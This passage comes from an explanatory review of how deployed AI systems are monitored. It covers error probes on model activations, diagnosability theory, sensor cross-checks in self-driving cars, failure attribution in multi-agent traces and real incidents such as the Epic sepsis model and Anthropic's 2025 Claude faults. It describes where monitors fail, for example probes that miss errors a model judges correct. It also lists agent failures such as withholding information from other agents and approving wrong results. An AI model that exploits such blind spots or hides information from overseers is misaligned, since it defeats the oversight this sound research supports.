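It is harder to rule out that the probes detect difficult questions rather than mistakes. Orgad and colleagues applied one probe to the activations before the answer began, when the model had not yet made a mistake to detect. On trivia, this probe still had about three-quarters of the later probe's advantage over guessing. Much of the later probe's advantage may therefore come from detecting that a question is hard for the model.

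Comparing several answers to one question rules out this explanation, because the answers share the same topic and difficulty. Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose the best of 30 sampled answers to each question. This improved accuracy on all three tasks they tried, by 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions, including those that the model usually got wrong but sometimes got right. So the activations carry information about the particular answer, and a probe can use it to select a right answer that the model rarely gives.

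The information about errors in a network's activations may reflect the model's own judgement of an answer rather than whether the answer is correct. The two usually agree, so *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) examines cases where they conflict. Directions in activation space derived from correctness labels often tracked the model's later judgement of the answer instead of its correctness. The direction that transferred best between topics was also more closely tied to that judgement, so successful transfer doesn't prove that a probe detects correctness. If a model has learned a misconception and judges its wrong answer to be right, such a probe would probably not flag the error.

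A probe on one model's activations can also detect errors in text that another model wrote. When Obeso and colleagues ran one model's text through a second model and used the second model's probe, the AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the second model's own text. The probe may partly detect conflicts between a claim and what the second model has learned.

In a causal test, researchers replace the activation h with h + αw, where w is the probe's direction and α sets the strength and sign of the change, and let the network continue. If the network uses that direction to produce its output, its errors should become more or less frequent. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that its probes could detect hallucinations but that steering the activations did not correct them. Later layers may not use the information that the probe finds, or the researchers may have steered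 at the wrong layer or with the wrong strength.

Other directions in a network's activations do affect its behaviour. Obeso and colleagues cite research that found directions for whether a model knows a particular person or place, and changing these altered whether the model answered or declined. This is evidence that networks represent some gaps in their knowledge, but it does not show that they represent their errors. A monitor can work even if networks represent neither, as long as activations and errors stay associated.

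### Reading words from activations

A probe finds only the property it was trained to find. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a way to translate activations into words without choosing a property first. For each layer ℓ, they estimate how a small change in the activation h at token t would change the final layer's activation at that token and later ones:

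J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

taken over positions t, later positions t′ and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The top tokens are words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" scored highly in a readout of its activations just before the model named it. Replacing the activation's soccer component with the rugby one changed the answer to "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely outputs 88% of the time. In another test, the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. The readout showed "nine" in middle layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither word appeared in the text.

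These experiments give much better causal evidence than most probes do, but they test what the model can report and compute with, not whether its answers are right. In one example, words in the readout show the model detecting a bug in code it was given. To use the readout as an error monitor, engineers would have to measure how often such words appear with wrong answers and how often with right ones.

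A word's absence from the readout would also be weak evidence that the model wasn't using the concept. The readable part accounts for at most about 10% of the variation in the activations. When the model was asked to continue a story set in the past, it used the past tense correctly, but the word "past" appeared in the readout only when the question was about the tense. The method also works mainly for concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary.

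### Cost and access

Once trained, a linear probe takes almost no compute to run. On a model with 70 billion parameters, it needs about 8,000 multiplications per token, while producing the token takes roughly 70 billion. Kossen and colleagues estimate that using semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much compute as generating an answer alone. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces the number of samples needed for the same performance by an average of 41%, but the model still has to generate several full answers.

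Some comparisons understate how well sampling-based methods detect errors. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000 for a linear probe and at most 0.541 for sampling-based methods. Its tests used answers supplied by the benchmarks. If a question appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, a measure of how much the model's own answers vary gives both the same score, so its AUROC can't exceed 0.5. The probes were also trained and tested on the same datasets. *PARALLAX* (2026) points out that supplied answers can also mislead because activations meant to come from before the answer may already encode its text.

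Customers who reach a model only through a company's interface can't record its activations, but they can pass its text through an open-weight model and probe that model's activations instead. *Grounding Probes* (2026) does this to detect statements that a source document doesn't support, including in text from two closed models, although most of its evidence comes from one benchmark. Checking facts about the world also requires an open-weight model that has learned enough of them. Obeso and colleagues found that every probe did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because that text contains true facts that a smaller model never learned.

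A probe is fitted to a particular model, layer and numerical precision, so engineers have to refit it when they change the model. Refitting takes under an hour of computing per model in *Grounding Probes*, plus a search for the best layer if the model's design is unfamiliar. Operators also need labelled examples from their own traffic to set the alarm threshold, because the share of unsupported statements there may differ greatly from the benchmark's.

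## Which component of a larger system is at fault?

A probe examines one model, but many deployed systems combine several components. A self-driving car, for example, may look for obstacles with a camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser scanner), then merge the results. If the merged result is wrong, engineers want to know which component failed. They don't have the correct answer to check each component against while the car is moving, but they can compare the components' outputs with one another.

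Diagnosability is the number of simultaneous faults that such tests can identify unambiguously. It depends on whether different sets of faulty components can produce the same test results, as Kalman's observability depends on whether different states can produce the same measurements.

### Units that test one another

Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966) introduced the standard model of this problem, now known as the PMC model, in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*. A system consists of n units, such as the processors in a large computer, and each unit tests some of the others. A working unit always reports correctly whether the unit it tests is faulty, while a faulty unit may report anything. Engineers call the complete list of reports the syndrome.

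Preparata and colleagues proved that if up to t units may be faulty, identifying every faulty one from a single set of test results (a syndrome) requires at least 2t + 1 units, each tested by at least t others.

2t units are too few because two different sets of faults can produce the same syndrome. If the units are divided into two halves, A and B, and every unit in A is faulty, the units in B correctly report that B works and A is faulty. The units in A may report the reverse, that A works and B is faulty. The syndrome could be exactly the same if B were the faulty half. With 2t + 1 units that all test one another, at least t + 1 working units report that the others in their group work. A group that large can't be entirely faulty, so engineers can trust its reports.

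The other condition is necessary because if a unit had fewer than t testers, all of them could be faulty. Their reports would then be worthless, and the unit itself might or might not be faulty, since the limit of t allows at least one more fault. *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* (Hakimi and Amin, 1974) showed that the two conditions are also sufficient if no two units test each other.

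Suppose five units form a ring and each tests the next. Five units are enough to identify two faulty ones, but here each unit has only one tester. If units 1 and 2 are both faulty, the only report on unit 2 comes from unit 1, so the test results may look the same as if unit 1 alone were faulty. If each unit also tested the one after that, the results would always identify both faulty units. The original ring still allows a slower repair. When one or two units are faulty, its test results always identify at least one of them, so engineers can replace that unit and test again.

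### Three modules that compare outputs

A monitor usually compares the outputs of two perception modules, rather than the modules reporting on one another, and the test fails if the outputs disagree. For example, if a camera, a lidar and a radar each report the position of the nearest obstacle, the monitor can compare those positions two at a time.

| Faulty modules | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar | Faulty module by majority |
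|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | disagree | disagree | agree | Camera |
| Camera and lidar, same error | agree | disagree | disagree | Radar |
| Camera and lidar, different errors | disagree | disagree | disagree | Unclear |
| All three, same error | agree | agree | agree | None |

Under the 2t + 1 rule, three modules are enough to identify one fault. But if the camera and the lidar both miss a deer, the majority rule identifies the radar as faulty. If the car then ignored its radar, it would lose the only module that had detected the deer.

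Knowing how often each failure occurs might help identify the faulty component, but repeating the comparisons would not. If the camera and lidar both miss the same obstacle in 2% of cases and the radar alone reports a nonexistent one in 0.5%, then when only the radar reports an obstacle, the odds are four to one that it is right.

### Finding faults in self-driving cars

*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) adapts the PMC model to perception modules, which produce different kinds of output at different rates. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) extends the method and tests it in a simulator on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The method represents a system as a diagnostic graph, which links each possible failure to the tests it could affect. The graph can also include known relations,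 such as the rule that a module has failed if its output is wrong.

Their version of Apollo has four modules: a camera, a lidar and a radar detector, and a fusion module that merges their results. Each output can be wrong in three ways. It can miss or invent an obstacle, place one more than 2.5 metres from its true position, or put one in the wrong class. The monitor checks all six pairs of outputs for each kind of error, which makes 18 tests. The diagnosability depends on how reliable these tests are:

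- If a test fails whenever either output is wrong, the diagnosability is 5.
- If a test may pass when both outputs are wrong, as when two modules make the same mistake, it is 3.
- If a test may pass whenever either output is wrong, it is 0.

In these figures, a wrong output and the module that produced it are separate failures. Two faulty modules count as at least four failures, so a diagnosability of 3 covers only one faulty module. This agrees with the PMC conditions, under which four units are too few to identify two faults.

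Antonante and colleagues compared three ways to identify the failures. The deterministic method finds the smallest set of failures that could explain the test results. In the experiments, it assumed that a test could pass even when an output was wrong, so it was not guaranteed to find the right set.

The probabilistic method finds the most likely set of failures using a factor graph, a model of how the probabilities of failures and test results depend on one another. Labelled runs supply the probabilities. In one version, a test passes with probability

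Π (1 − dᵢ) × Π (1 − aⱼ),

where the first product covers the failures that are present and the second those that are absent. Here dᵢ is the chance that the test detects failure i, and aⱼ is the chance of a false alarm about failure j. If d is 90%, a is 5%, and one of two possible failures is present, the test passes 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the time. The method can therefore treat a single failed test as a false alarm if the other tests contradict it.

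The learned method uses a graph neural network trained to predict the failures directly from the test results. The baseline is a simple rule that ranks the modules by reliability and, when two outputs disagree, treats the less reliable module as faulty.

The data came from ten simulated scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck, run at different times of day and in different weather. The table shows how often each method correctly judged whether a given failure was present. The last column combines tests from two successive moments.

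| Method | Outputs | Modules | All failures | All failures, two moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 96.7% | 83.0% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| Graph neural network (GraphSAGE) | 96.5% | 82.0% | 92.8% | 92.7% |
| Reliability rule | 94.7% | 85.6% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Smallest explanation | 93.7% | 83.2% | 91.1% | 89.3% |

The paper's text gives 96.7% as the factor graph's overall accuracy, but its results table shows this figure is for outputs alone. The factor graph's overall accuracy was less than one percentage point higher than that of the reliability rule at a single moment, and it was worse at identifying faulty modules. These accuracies look high partly because most failures are absent most of the time. The factor graph found only 67% of the failures that occurred, and 85% of the failures it reported were real.

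An alarm triggered by any failed test was right about whether anything had gone wrong 89% of the time, compared with 77% for the factor graph. The factor graph did worse mostly because it often misjudged whether any module had failed.

Antonante and colleagues also derive a limit on the average number of wrong judgements per sample. This limit doesn't depend on diagnosability. With N possible failures and m independent labelled samples, the true average exceeds the measured one by at most N√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)), with probability at least 1 − δ. The factor graph misjudged about 1.1 of the 16 possible failures per sample, so with 165 test samples and δ = 5%, the limit on the true average is about 2.8. But the samples are not really independent, because the monitor ran its tests every 0.3 seconds.

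### Tests over time

A monitor can stack the diagnostic graphs from several moments and add tests between them, such as a check that an obstacle has not suddenly vanished. Antonante and colleagues prove that the stack's diagnosability is at least that of its least diagnosable moment. If the whole stack contains no more failures than that moment's limit, no single moment can contain more either, so the monitor can identify each moment's failures from that moment's tests alone.

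In the experiments, however, stacking lowered the accuracy of the smallest-explanation method from 91.1% to 89.3%. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns what the tests could reveal if they behaved as assumed. This method's assumed diagnosability was already zero, and real tests between moments can raise false alarms, for example if the monitor misjudges how far an obstacle has moved.

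A further simulation shows how much the monitor depends on having several modules that can detect the same object. A deer crossed the road, a scenario absent from the training data. The radar detected it and the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. The deer then left the radar's field of view, and the camera and lidar both missed it. Their outputs agreed, so the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again.

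In ten runs of this scenario under different conditions, the first alarm came an average of 7.5 seconds before the collision, and there were no false alarms. The researchers suggest closing the gap with a test that assumes an obstacle still exists after it leaves a sensor's view.

### What an agent's trace records

In a team of agents built on language models, each agent often does a different job, such as planning, searching the web or writing code, so a monitor has no matching outputs to compare. Engineers instead rely on the trace, a record of the run divided into spans, one for each operation. The span for a call to a language model typically records the prompt, the settings and the reply. The span for a tool call records the request, the result and any error message. Links between spans show how one agent handed work to another.

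Some failures are easy to find in a trace, such as an error message from a service that has received too many requests, but others look like normal operation. In an example from *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), an agent wrote that it would call a search agent, but its code only printed the task description.

The TRAIL dataset contains 148 traces of agents answering research questions or fixing software bugs. Annotators marked 841 errors, in 575 of the 1,987 spans. The errors include faulty reasoning (such as misreading a tool's result), poor planning (such as repeating the same call) and system faults (such as a missing access key). The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 11% at identifying both the type and the location of the errors. Some traces were too long for the models to read in full. The researchers gave the bug-fixing agent extra restrictions to provoke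 errors, so the mix of errors may differ from that in ordinary use.

Cemri and colleagues (2025) developed a widely used taxonomy of failures in teams of agents, called MAST. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the first version came from experts' annotations of 150 tasks in five software frameworks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes a later version with 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, labelled by a language model. MAST has 14 types of failure in three groups:

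- System design, which includes ignoring the instructions for the task.
- Misalignment between agents, which includes withholding information and ignoring another agent's input.
- Task verification, which includes stopping too early and approving a wrong result.

Cemri and colleagues argue that better language models alone will not prevent all these failures, because some come from how the agents are organised. The choice of model still matters. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own agents and found consistently fewer failures with Gemini 3 Flash than with the other two models it tested.

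A category describes a failure but doesn't show where it began. Some failures also fit several categories, so *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows more than one label per run.

### Finding the responsible agent and step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs. For each run, experts named the agent and the step responsible for the failure. Automatically generated teams of agents produced 126 of the runs, none longer than ten steps. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and had up to 130 steps.

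The researchers used GPT-4o to look for mistakes in the logs in three ways: giving it the whole log at once, giving it one step at a time until it found a mistake, and repeatedly asking it which half of the log contained the mistake. The table shows the results when GPT-4o was not given the right answer to the task.

| Method | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
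|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| One step at a time | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

On the generated teams, every method was worse than chance at finding the responsible step. Giving the step-by-step method the task's correct answer raised its accuracy from 15.3% to 25.5%, but an operator monitoring live runs usually doesn't have that answer. On the longest logs, all three methods found almost none of the responsible steps.

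The methods were more useful when their results were aggregated across runs. On the Magentic-One runs, all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible. Engineers could use this result to decide which agent to improve first, although a method that always named that agent would also have identified it correctly.

Newer methods are much better at finding the step at fault. *FALAT* (2026), which searches the log by following the dependencies between steps, found it in 46.0% of the generated-team runs and 29.1% of the Magentic-One runs. *ReCast* (2026), which learns a numerical representation of each step, reports 45.4% and 33.3%. There are only 58 Magentic-One runs, so the standard error is about 6 points and the difference between the two methods on those runs could easily be chance. *DeFA* (2026), which links each step to its sources and later effects,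 reports up to 52.7% on Who&When.

Accuracy is higher still on Who&When Pro, a larger dataset whose runs contain errors that researchers inserted deliberately, as *BLADE* (2026) notes. *DeFA* found the step with the inserted error in up to 80.3% of the text-only runs. The simpler method of checking one step at a time achieved 66% to 72%, so much of the improvement over Who&When may come from easier cases, because one inserted error is a clear cause and natural failures often contain several mistakes. Even on these cases, *DeFA* identified the type of error only 34% to 41% of the time.

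*POIROT* (2026) has the agents audit one another, much like the units in the PMC model. It uses 121 runs from Who&When, 23 with two agents, 89 with three and 9 with four. Under the PMC conditions, agents that gave only "faulty" or "not faulty" verdicts could not be guaranteed to find even one fault in a team of two, or two faults in a team of four. The PMC model also assumes that working units always test others correctly, which is unrealistic for language models. However, agents can give reasons for their verdicts, and engineers can check those reasons against the trace.

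### Which step was the first wrong one?

The responsible step is hard to identify partly because it depends on how "responsible" is defined. In this invented run, a user asks for the cheapest fare on 5 May. The last column gives the chance that the agents would still reach the right answer if they continued from that point.

| Step | What happens | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The planner receives the request | 80% |
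| 1 | The planner writes 3 May by mistake | 70% |
| 2 | The searcher notices and searches for 5 May | 80% |
| 3 | The searcher misreads a $420 fare as $240 | 30% |
| 4 | The checker approves the fare without opening the page | 0% |

The first mistake was at step 1, but the searcher corrected it. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) looks for the earliest wrong action that contributed to the failure, which is step 3. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) looks for the step at which the failure becomes unrecoverable, which is step 4.

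Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it would make the run succeed, and choose the earliest decisive mistake. Their formal definition also corrects the later actions. Taken literally, this makes step 1 decisive, because the misread fare would be corrected too. If the later agents instead repeated their original mistakes, the run would still fail after step 1 was corrected, and step 3 would be decisive.

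But that version fails when a run contains two independent mistakes, each enough to make the answer wrong. If another agent had also named the wrong airline, correcting only the fare or only the airline would leave the answer wrong, so no single step would be decisive.

Mistakes can also be harmful only in combination. Suppose the searcher reports a fare of 420 without a currency, and the writer assumes that it is in euros. Correcting either action would prevent the error. The earliest-mistake rule selects the searcher only because it acted first. Both agents may also have followed their instructions. As *The Ineliminable Anchor* points out, accidents can arise from interactions between components that all work as designed. Here the best repair may be to require a currency in every message about prices, but a dataset that names one responsible agent per failure can't record that.

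*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows several perspectives on each failure and scores methods by how well they rank the steps that could be at fault.

### Replaying a run or reading its log

Zhang and colleagues' definition describes an experiment, but their annotators read the logs instead of running it. Three experts spent 84 hours on the 184 failures, about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels. They sometimes had to visit the websites an agent had used, to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Accuracy on Who&When therefore measures agreement with the experts' judgement of what would have happened.

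To test such a judgement, an engineer can restore the system to its state just before a step, substitute a corrected action and let the agents continue. Because agents behave differently from run to run, one success proves little. In the fare example, the agents would have recovered from the misread fare 30% of the time anyway. The engineer should therefore repeat the replay and estimate

effect of the mistake = P(success | corrected action) − P(success | original action).

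If correcting step 3 restores the chance of success to 80%, the effect is 50 percentage points. With 20 replays of each version, the standard error of the effect is about 14 points, so an effect this large would be clear.

An engineer who doesn't know the correct action can restart the run after each step and estimate the last column of the table. The chance of success falls by 10 percentage points at step 1, recovers them at step 2, then falls by 50 at step 3 and 30 at step 4. This shows how much damage each step did, so the engineer doesn't have to blame a single step. But with 25 restarts per step, enough for a standard error of at most 10 points, a 50-step run would need 1,250 partial runs.

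Replays also require a way to check the final answer. They need a copy of the original environment too, because websites change and an agent that sent an email or deleted a file can't safely repeat that outside a test environment.

Reading a log avoids these problems. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, giving GPT-4o a whole Magentic-One log used about 17,000 tokens, and having it check the log step by step used about 88,000. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* found that combining up to ten readings from each of three models steadily improved the ranking of steps. But repeated readings may share the same mistake, and none of them shows what would have happened if a step had been different.

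Engineers can also combine the two approaches. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes AgenTracer, an eight-billion-parameter model trained to read logs, using runs labelled by replaying them or inserting faults. The resource-intensive replays are then needed only for training.

Another option is to read the log first and replay only the suspicious part. When GPT-4o was given the whole log of a Magentic-One run, it chose a step within five steps of the experts' choice 43% of the time. In a 50-step run, replaying only the chosen step and the five on either side would take about a fifth of the work of replaying every step. If the responsible step were outside that range, the chance of success would stay roughly constant across the replays, and the engineer would know to look elsewhere.

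## How well does monitoring work in real deployments?

Most results so far come from benchmarks, simulations or old records rather than live systems. In these settings, researchers know the right answers and often create the faults themselves. Of the 94 sources Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 78 present a monitoring method or tool. Forty-five of these give no formal evaluation, 24 report an offline or controlled one, and nine report one in live production.

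Of the 45 without an evaluation, 42 come from sources outside academic publishing, mostly vendors' websites. Vendors may have tested their products privately, so the counts show how little outsiders can check, and some of these tools may work well. The review also left out methods that researchers had tried only on benchmarks, so the share of all published methods with a live evaluation is probably lower than nine in 78.

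The evidence is weakest for generative AI, where 33 of the 50 sources are tool websites. One vendor claims more than 4,000 teams use its product, and another claims it has monitored over 10 billion model runs. These figures measure adoption and don't show how many faults the tools caught or how many of their alarms were false. A third vendor reports that incidents get resolved 20% to 30% faster, but without a formal evaluation.

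Existing evaluations mostly measure technical performance, such as detection accuracy and speed. Only two are user studies, and few examine whether monitoring improved results for the business or its customers.

### More help with detection than with diagnosis

Naveed and colleagues also counted how many sources report each difficulty with monitoring and how many offer a way to address at least part of it. The table shows some of their counts.

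| Difficulty | Sources reporting it | Sources addressing part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear responsibilities and missing skills | 30 | 10 |
| Deciding what to monitor, and at what cost | 19 | 9 |
| Missing or late labels | 15 | 8 |
| Noisy alerts and badly set thresholds | 15 | 19 |
| Linking model metrics to business results | 10 | 3 |
| Telling drift from normal variation | 9 | 18 |

The most common complaint, found in 31 sources, is that it is hard to tell which component caused a fault, and only a few sources offer direct help with this. The table counts a source as addressing a difficulty if it tackles any aspect of it, so a high count doesn't mean the difficulty has been solved. For example, 19 sources address noisy alerts, but engineers still report too many false alarms.

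Most tools monitor only part of a system, which makes causes harder to find. Naveed and colleagues divide a system into five layers: data preparation, the model, agents, servers, and the application. No source covers all five, and eight cover four. Some systems don't need all five, since an ordinary classifier, such as a fraud detector, has no agents to monitor. But a tool that monitors only the model can't show whether a change in its outputs began in the data, on the servers, or in the world.

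Software usually detects a change and sends an alert, and then a person reads the logs to work out what happened. Most of the automatic responses in the review either block unacceptable outputs or retrain the model. Both usually run before anyone has established the cause. If the cause is a broken data pipeline, retraining may teach the model to expect the broken data.

Only two of the 94 sources monitor concept shift. Far more track changes in inputs or predictions, which would miss the taxi recession.

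### What teams record, and what they keep in their heads

Leest and colleagues asked 37 practitioners how they monitor their models, in seven focus groups at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Each group described real incidents and how the team had noticed and explained them.

Six of the seven groups tracked statistics of the model's predictions, such as the share of positive ones. Five tracked the inputs at the moment of prediction, four tracked the actions taken based on the predictions, and four tracked outcomes such as sales. Teams used the predictions as a general check for problems, since trouble anywhere upstream tends to change them. For the same reason, it is hard to tell from a change in the predictions where the trouble began.

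Teams sometimes found faults through signals meant for something else. One team had an alert on its model's throughput (requests handled per second) to catch server failures. When throughput fell, an engineer discovered that an upstream system had stopped sending one of the input features. Another team noticed only after a few months that a filter had been discarding a quarter of its data.

To trace a fault, engineers need to know which tables and transformations feed which features. Only two groups had a graph of these dependencies, generated by the software that schedules their data jobs. One team used its graph to quickly find the filter that had shrunk its sample. A team in a group without one spent about two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in the software that imports its data.

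That second team had kept a record of every configuration change, but nothing compared the dates of the changes with those of the alerts. A list of everything that changed shortly before an alert would not prove the cause, but it would have left the engineers with far fewer possible causes to check.

Splitting the data by customer group can also narrow the search for the cause of a problem. One team saw its predictions shift in every group at once, although the symptoms differed. A holiday or a sales campaign would more likely have affected only some groups, so the team suspected an internal fault. The cause was an outage in a system that supplied its data.

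Much of the knowledge teams use to interpret such changes is not written down. In five groups, teams relied on colleagues to notice when outputs looked wrong. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one participant said. Analysts often know that a marketing campaign or a supply problem explains a change in the data, but the teams had no system for recording such events. In one case, a model retrained automatically on data from a temporary event, and its performance fell when the event ended.

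Some of this knowledge is easy to write down. Two groups had automated rules, such as that about 5% of predictions should be positive. A jump to 20% means either the population or the model has changed. But people don't always agree on what counts as correct. Data scientists may accept predictions that match the true frequency of an event, while managers expect the model to trigger a certain number of actions.

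Outcomes were hard to use because acting on the model's predictions often changed them, as with the treated hospital patients. Some teams left a small random share of cases untouched for comparison. Others couldn't do this because of regulations or the consequences of missing a case.

None of the participants used causal graphs in production to attribute a shift to its sources, although researchers have proposed several such methods. The study can't show how common any of these practices are, because seven groups are too few and the participants described their own work, which Leest and colleagues did not check against dashboards, alert settings or incident records.

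### Missing labels, missing baselines and drift

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a US government report, found similar difficulties among a larger group. It drew on 87 papers and three workshops that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held in 2025. About 200 outside experts attended the workshops, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies.

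The report lists three barriers to checking whether a system still works as intended: operators lack high-quality labelled data, they struggle to detect drift and falling performance, and long-term tracking takes a lot of work. It separately classes the lack of set baselines and alert thresholds as a gap, meaning an issue that has received too little attention.

Missing baselines may be the easiest of these problems to fix. An operator can't always get labels quickly, but can often measure a model's accuracy on a labelled local sample before relying on it. Without that baseline, later labels can show how accurate the model is but not whether it has got worse. Workshop participants also said it is often unclear what to do once a monitor finds an anomaly. Rao and colleagues collected opinions, so their report shows what concerns practitioners but not how often each problem occurs.

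### Why most alarms can be false

When failures are rare, even a threshold that looks strict can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of a model's decisions fail, and a monitor catches 90% of the failures but also flags 5% of the good decisions. Of 10,000 decisions, the monitor flags 90 of the 100 failures and 495 of the 9,900 good decisions. About 15% of its 585 alarms are correct.

In general, if a share π of decisions fail, and the monitor flags a share s of the failures and a share f of the good decisions, then

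share of alarms that are right = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

| Decisions that fail | Failures caught | Good decisions flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 67% |

When failures are rare, nearly all alarms come from good decisions, so catching every failure would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct. Flagging fewer good decisions would raise it much more. That share is also far higher on a benchmark where 10% of decisions fail than in a deployment where 0.1% do, even if the monitor tells good decisions from bad ones equally well in both.

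One team in the study by Leest and colleagues reduced its false alarms by acting only when several signals changed together. Suppose two monitors each perform as in the first row of the table and make their mistakes independently. Both would flag 81 of the 100 failures but only about 25 of the 9,900 good decisions, so 77% of their joint alarms would be right. An operator who waited for both alarms would miss nine more failures than with one monitor. Real monitors often use the same data and make the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller.

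A monitor may still be worth having if 15% of its alarms are correct. If an engineer needs five minutes to check an alarm, checking the 585 alarms takes about 49 hours, or 33 minutes for each failure found. That is worth the time if each failure is a fraudulent payment of $10,000, but not if it is a poor film recommendation.

### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model, made by a large supplier of hospital record software, uses medical records to alert doctors to patients who may develop sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed the model when Wong and colleagues published an independent test in 2021. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* recounts that the model's AUROC in that test was 0.63, making it less accurate than earlier reports had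 suggested. It caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

These figures imply that for every 100 patients with sepsis, the model raised about 275 alerts, of which 33 were right, and missed the other 67 patients. Doctors would have had to check about eight alerts to find one real case.

The hospitals could have measured this themselves, because their records later show which patients had sepsis, although experts define it differently. But according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, health systems commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients. In the NIST report's terms, the hospitals had no local baseline. Nobody can say how long the fault took to find, because the model may never have worked as well in these hospitals as earlier reports suggested.

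A test at one hospital is also a poor guide to how a model will perform at another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites independent tests of the same version of a sepsis model with AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Some of this spread may come from how researchers evaluate the model. It updates its prediction throughout a patient's stay, and many studies use only the highest one. These studies count a high prediction as a success even if it came after doctors had started treatment, too late to warn them.

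Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that each hospital trains this version on its own data, whereas the first used the same fixed coefficients everywhere. The multicentre study tested the new version on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. These results are much better than the earlier 0.63, although differences in hospitals and sepsis definitions make a direct comparison unsafe.

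Even so, the study found that the new version produced a heavy burden of alerts, few of which were right. This is compatible with its AUROC because the share of alerts that are right depends on how rare sepsis is, while AUROC doesn't. The study recommends that hospitals test the model locally and find ways to silence unnecessary alerts.

### Three faults in Claude

In the Claude incident of 2025, Anthropic had a baseline and regularly monitored its models with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics. It also made spot checks and released changes to small groups of users first. Three faults still reached users. The table shows when each began and when Anthropic deployed a fix or withdrew the faulty change.

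| Fault | Began | Fixed or withdrawn | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | September 4 | 30 |
| Stray characters and syntax errors in answers | August 25 | September 2 | 8 |
| Likeliest next token sometimes dropped | August 25 or 26 | September 4 (Haiku 3.5), September 12 (Opus 3) | about 10 and 18 |

The fix for the routing fault did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until September 16. On its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), the company announced on September 12 that engineers had found the root causes, and it closed the incident on September 17, six weeks after the first fault began.

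Most requests went to the right servers, but about 30% of people who used Claude Code during the routing fault had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. If each request had an independent 1% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 36 requests would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

Once a request had gone to the wrong server, though, the follow-up messages usually went there too, so the failures were concentrated among some users, who had a much worse experience than others. Comparing answers from the two types of server would have been a more sensitive test than checking average quality. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which should make such faults easier to catch.

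Complaints rose sharply on August 29, the day the load-balancing change made the routing fault worse. Engineers did not connect the two at first because the change was routine. Like the team whose search took two weeks, they had a record of changes and a sign that something was wrong, but no quick way to match them.

The token fault was harder to foresee. A temporary repair from December 2024 had been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler, the software that translates the model's code for the chips it runs on. When engineers removed the repair in August, believing they had fixed the underlying problem, the bug began to affect answers. Until then, monitoring Claude's answers would have shown no symptoms, and only a direct test of the faulty operation could have found the bug.

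All these details come from the company's own account, and outsiders can't check the shares of requests it reports. But the account is unusually specific about what the company's evaluations missed.

### Two intrusions by OpenAI's agents

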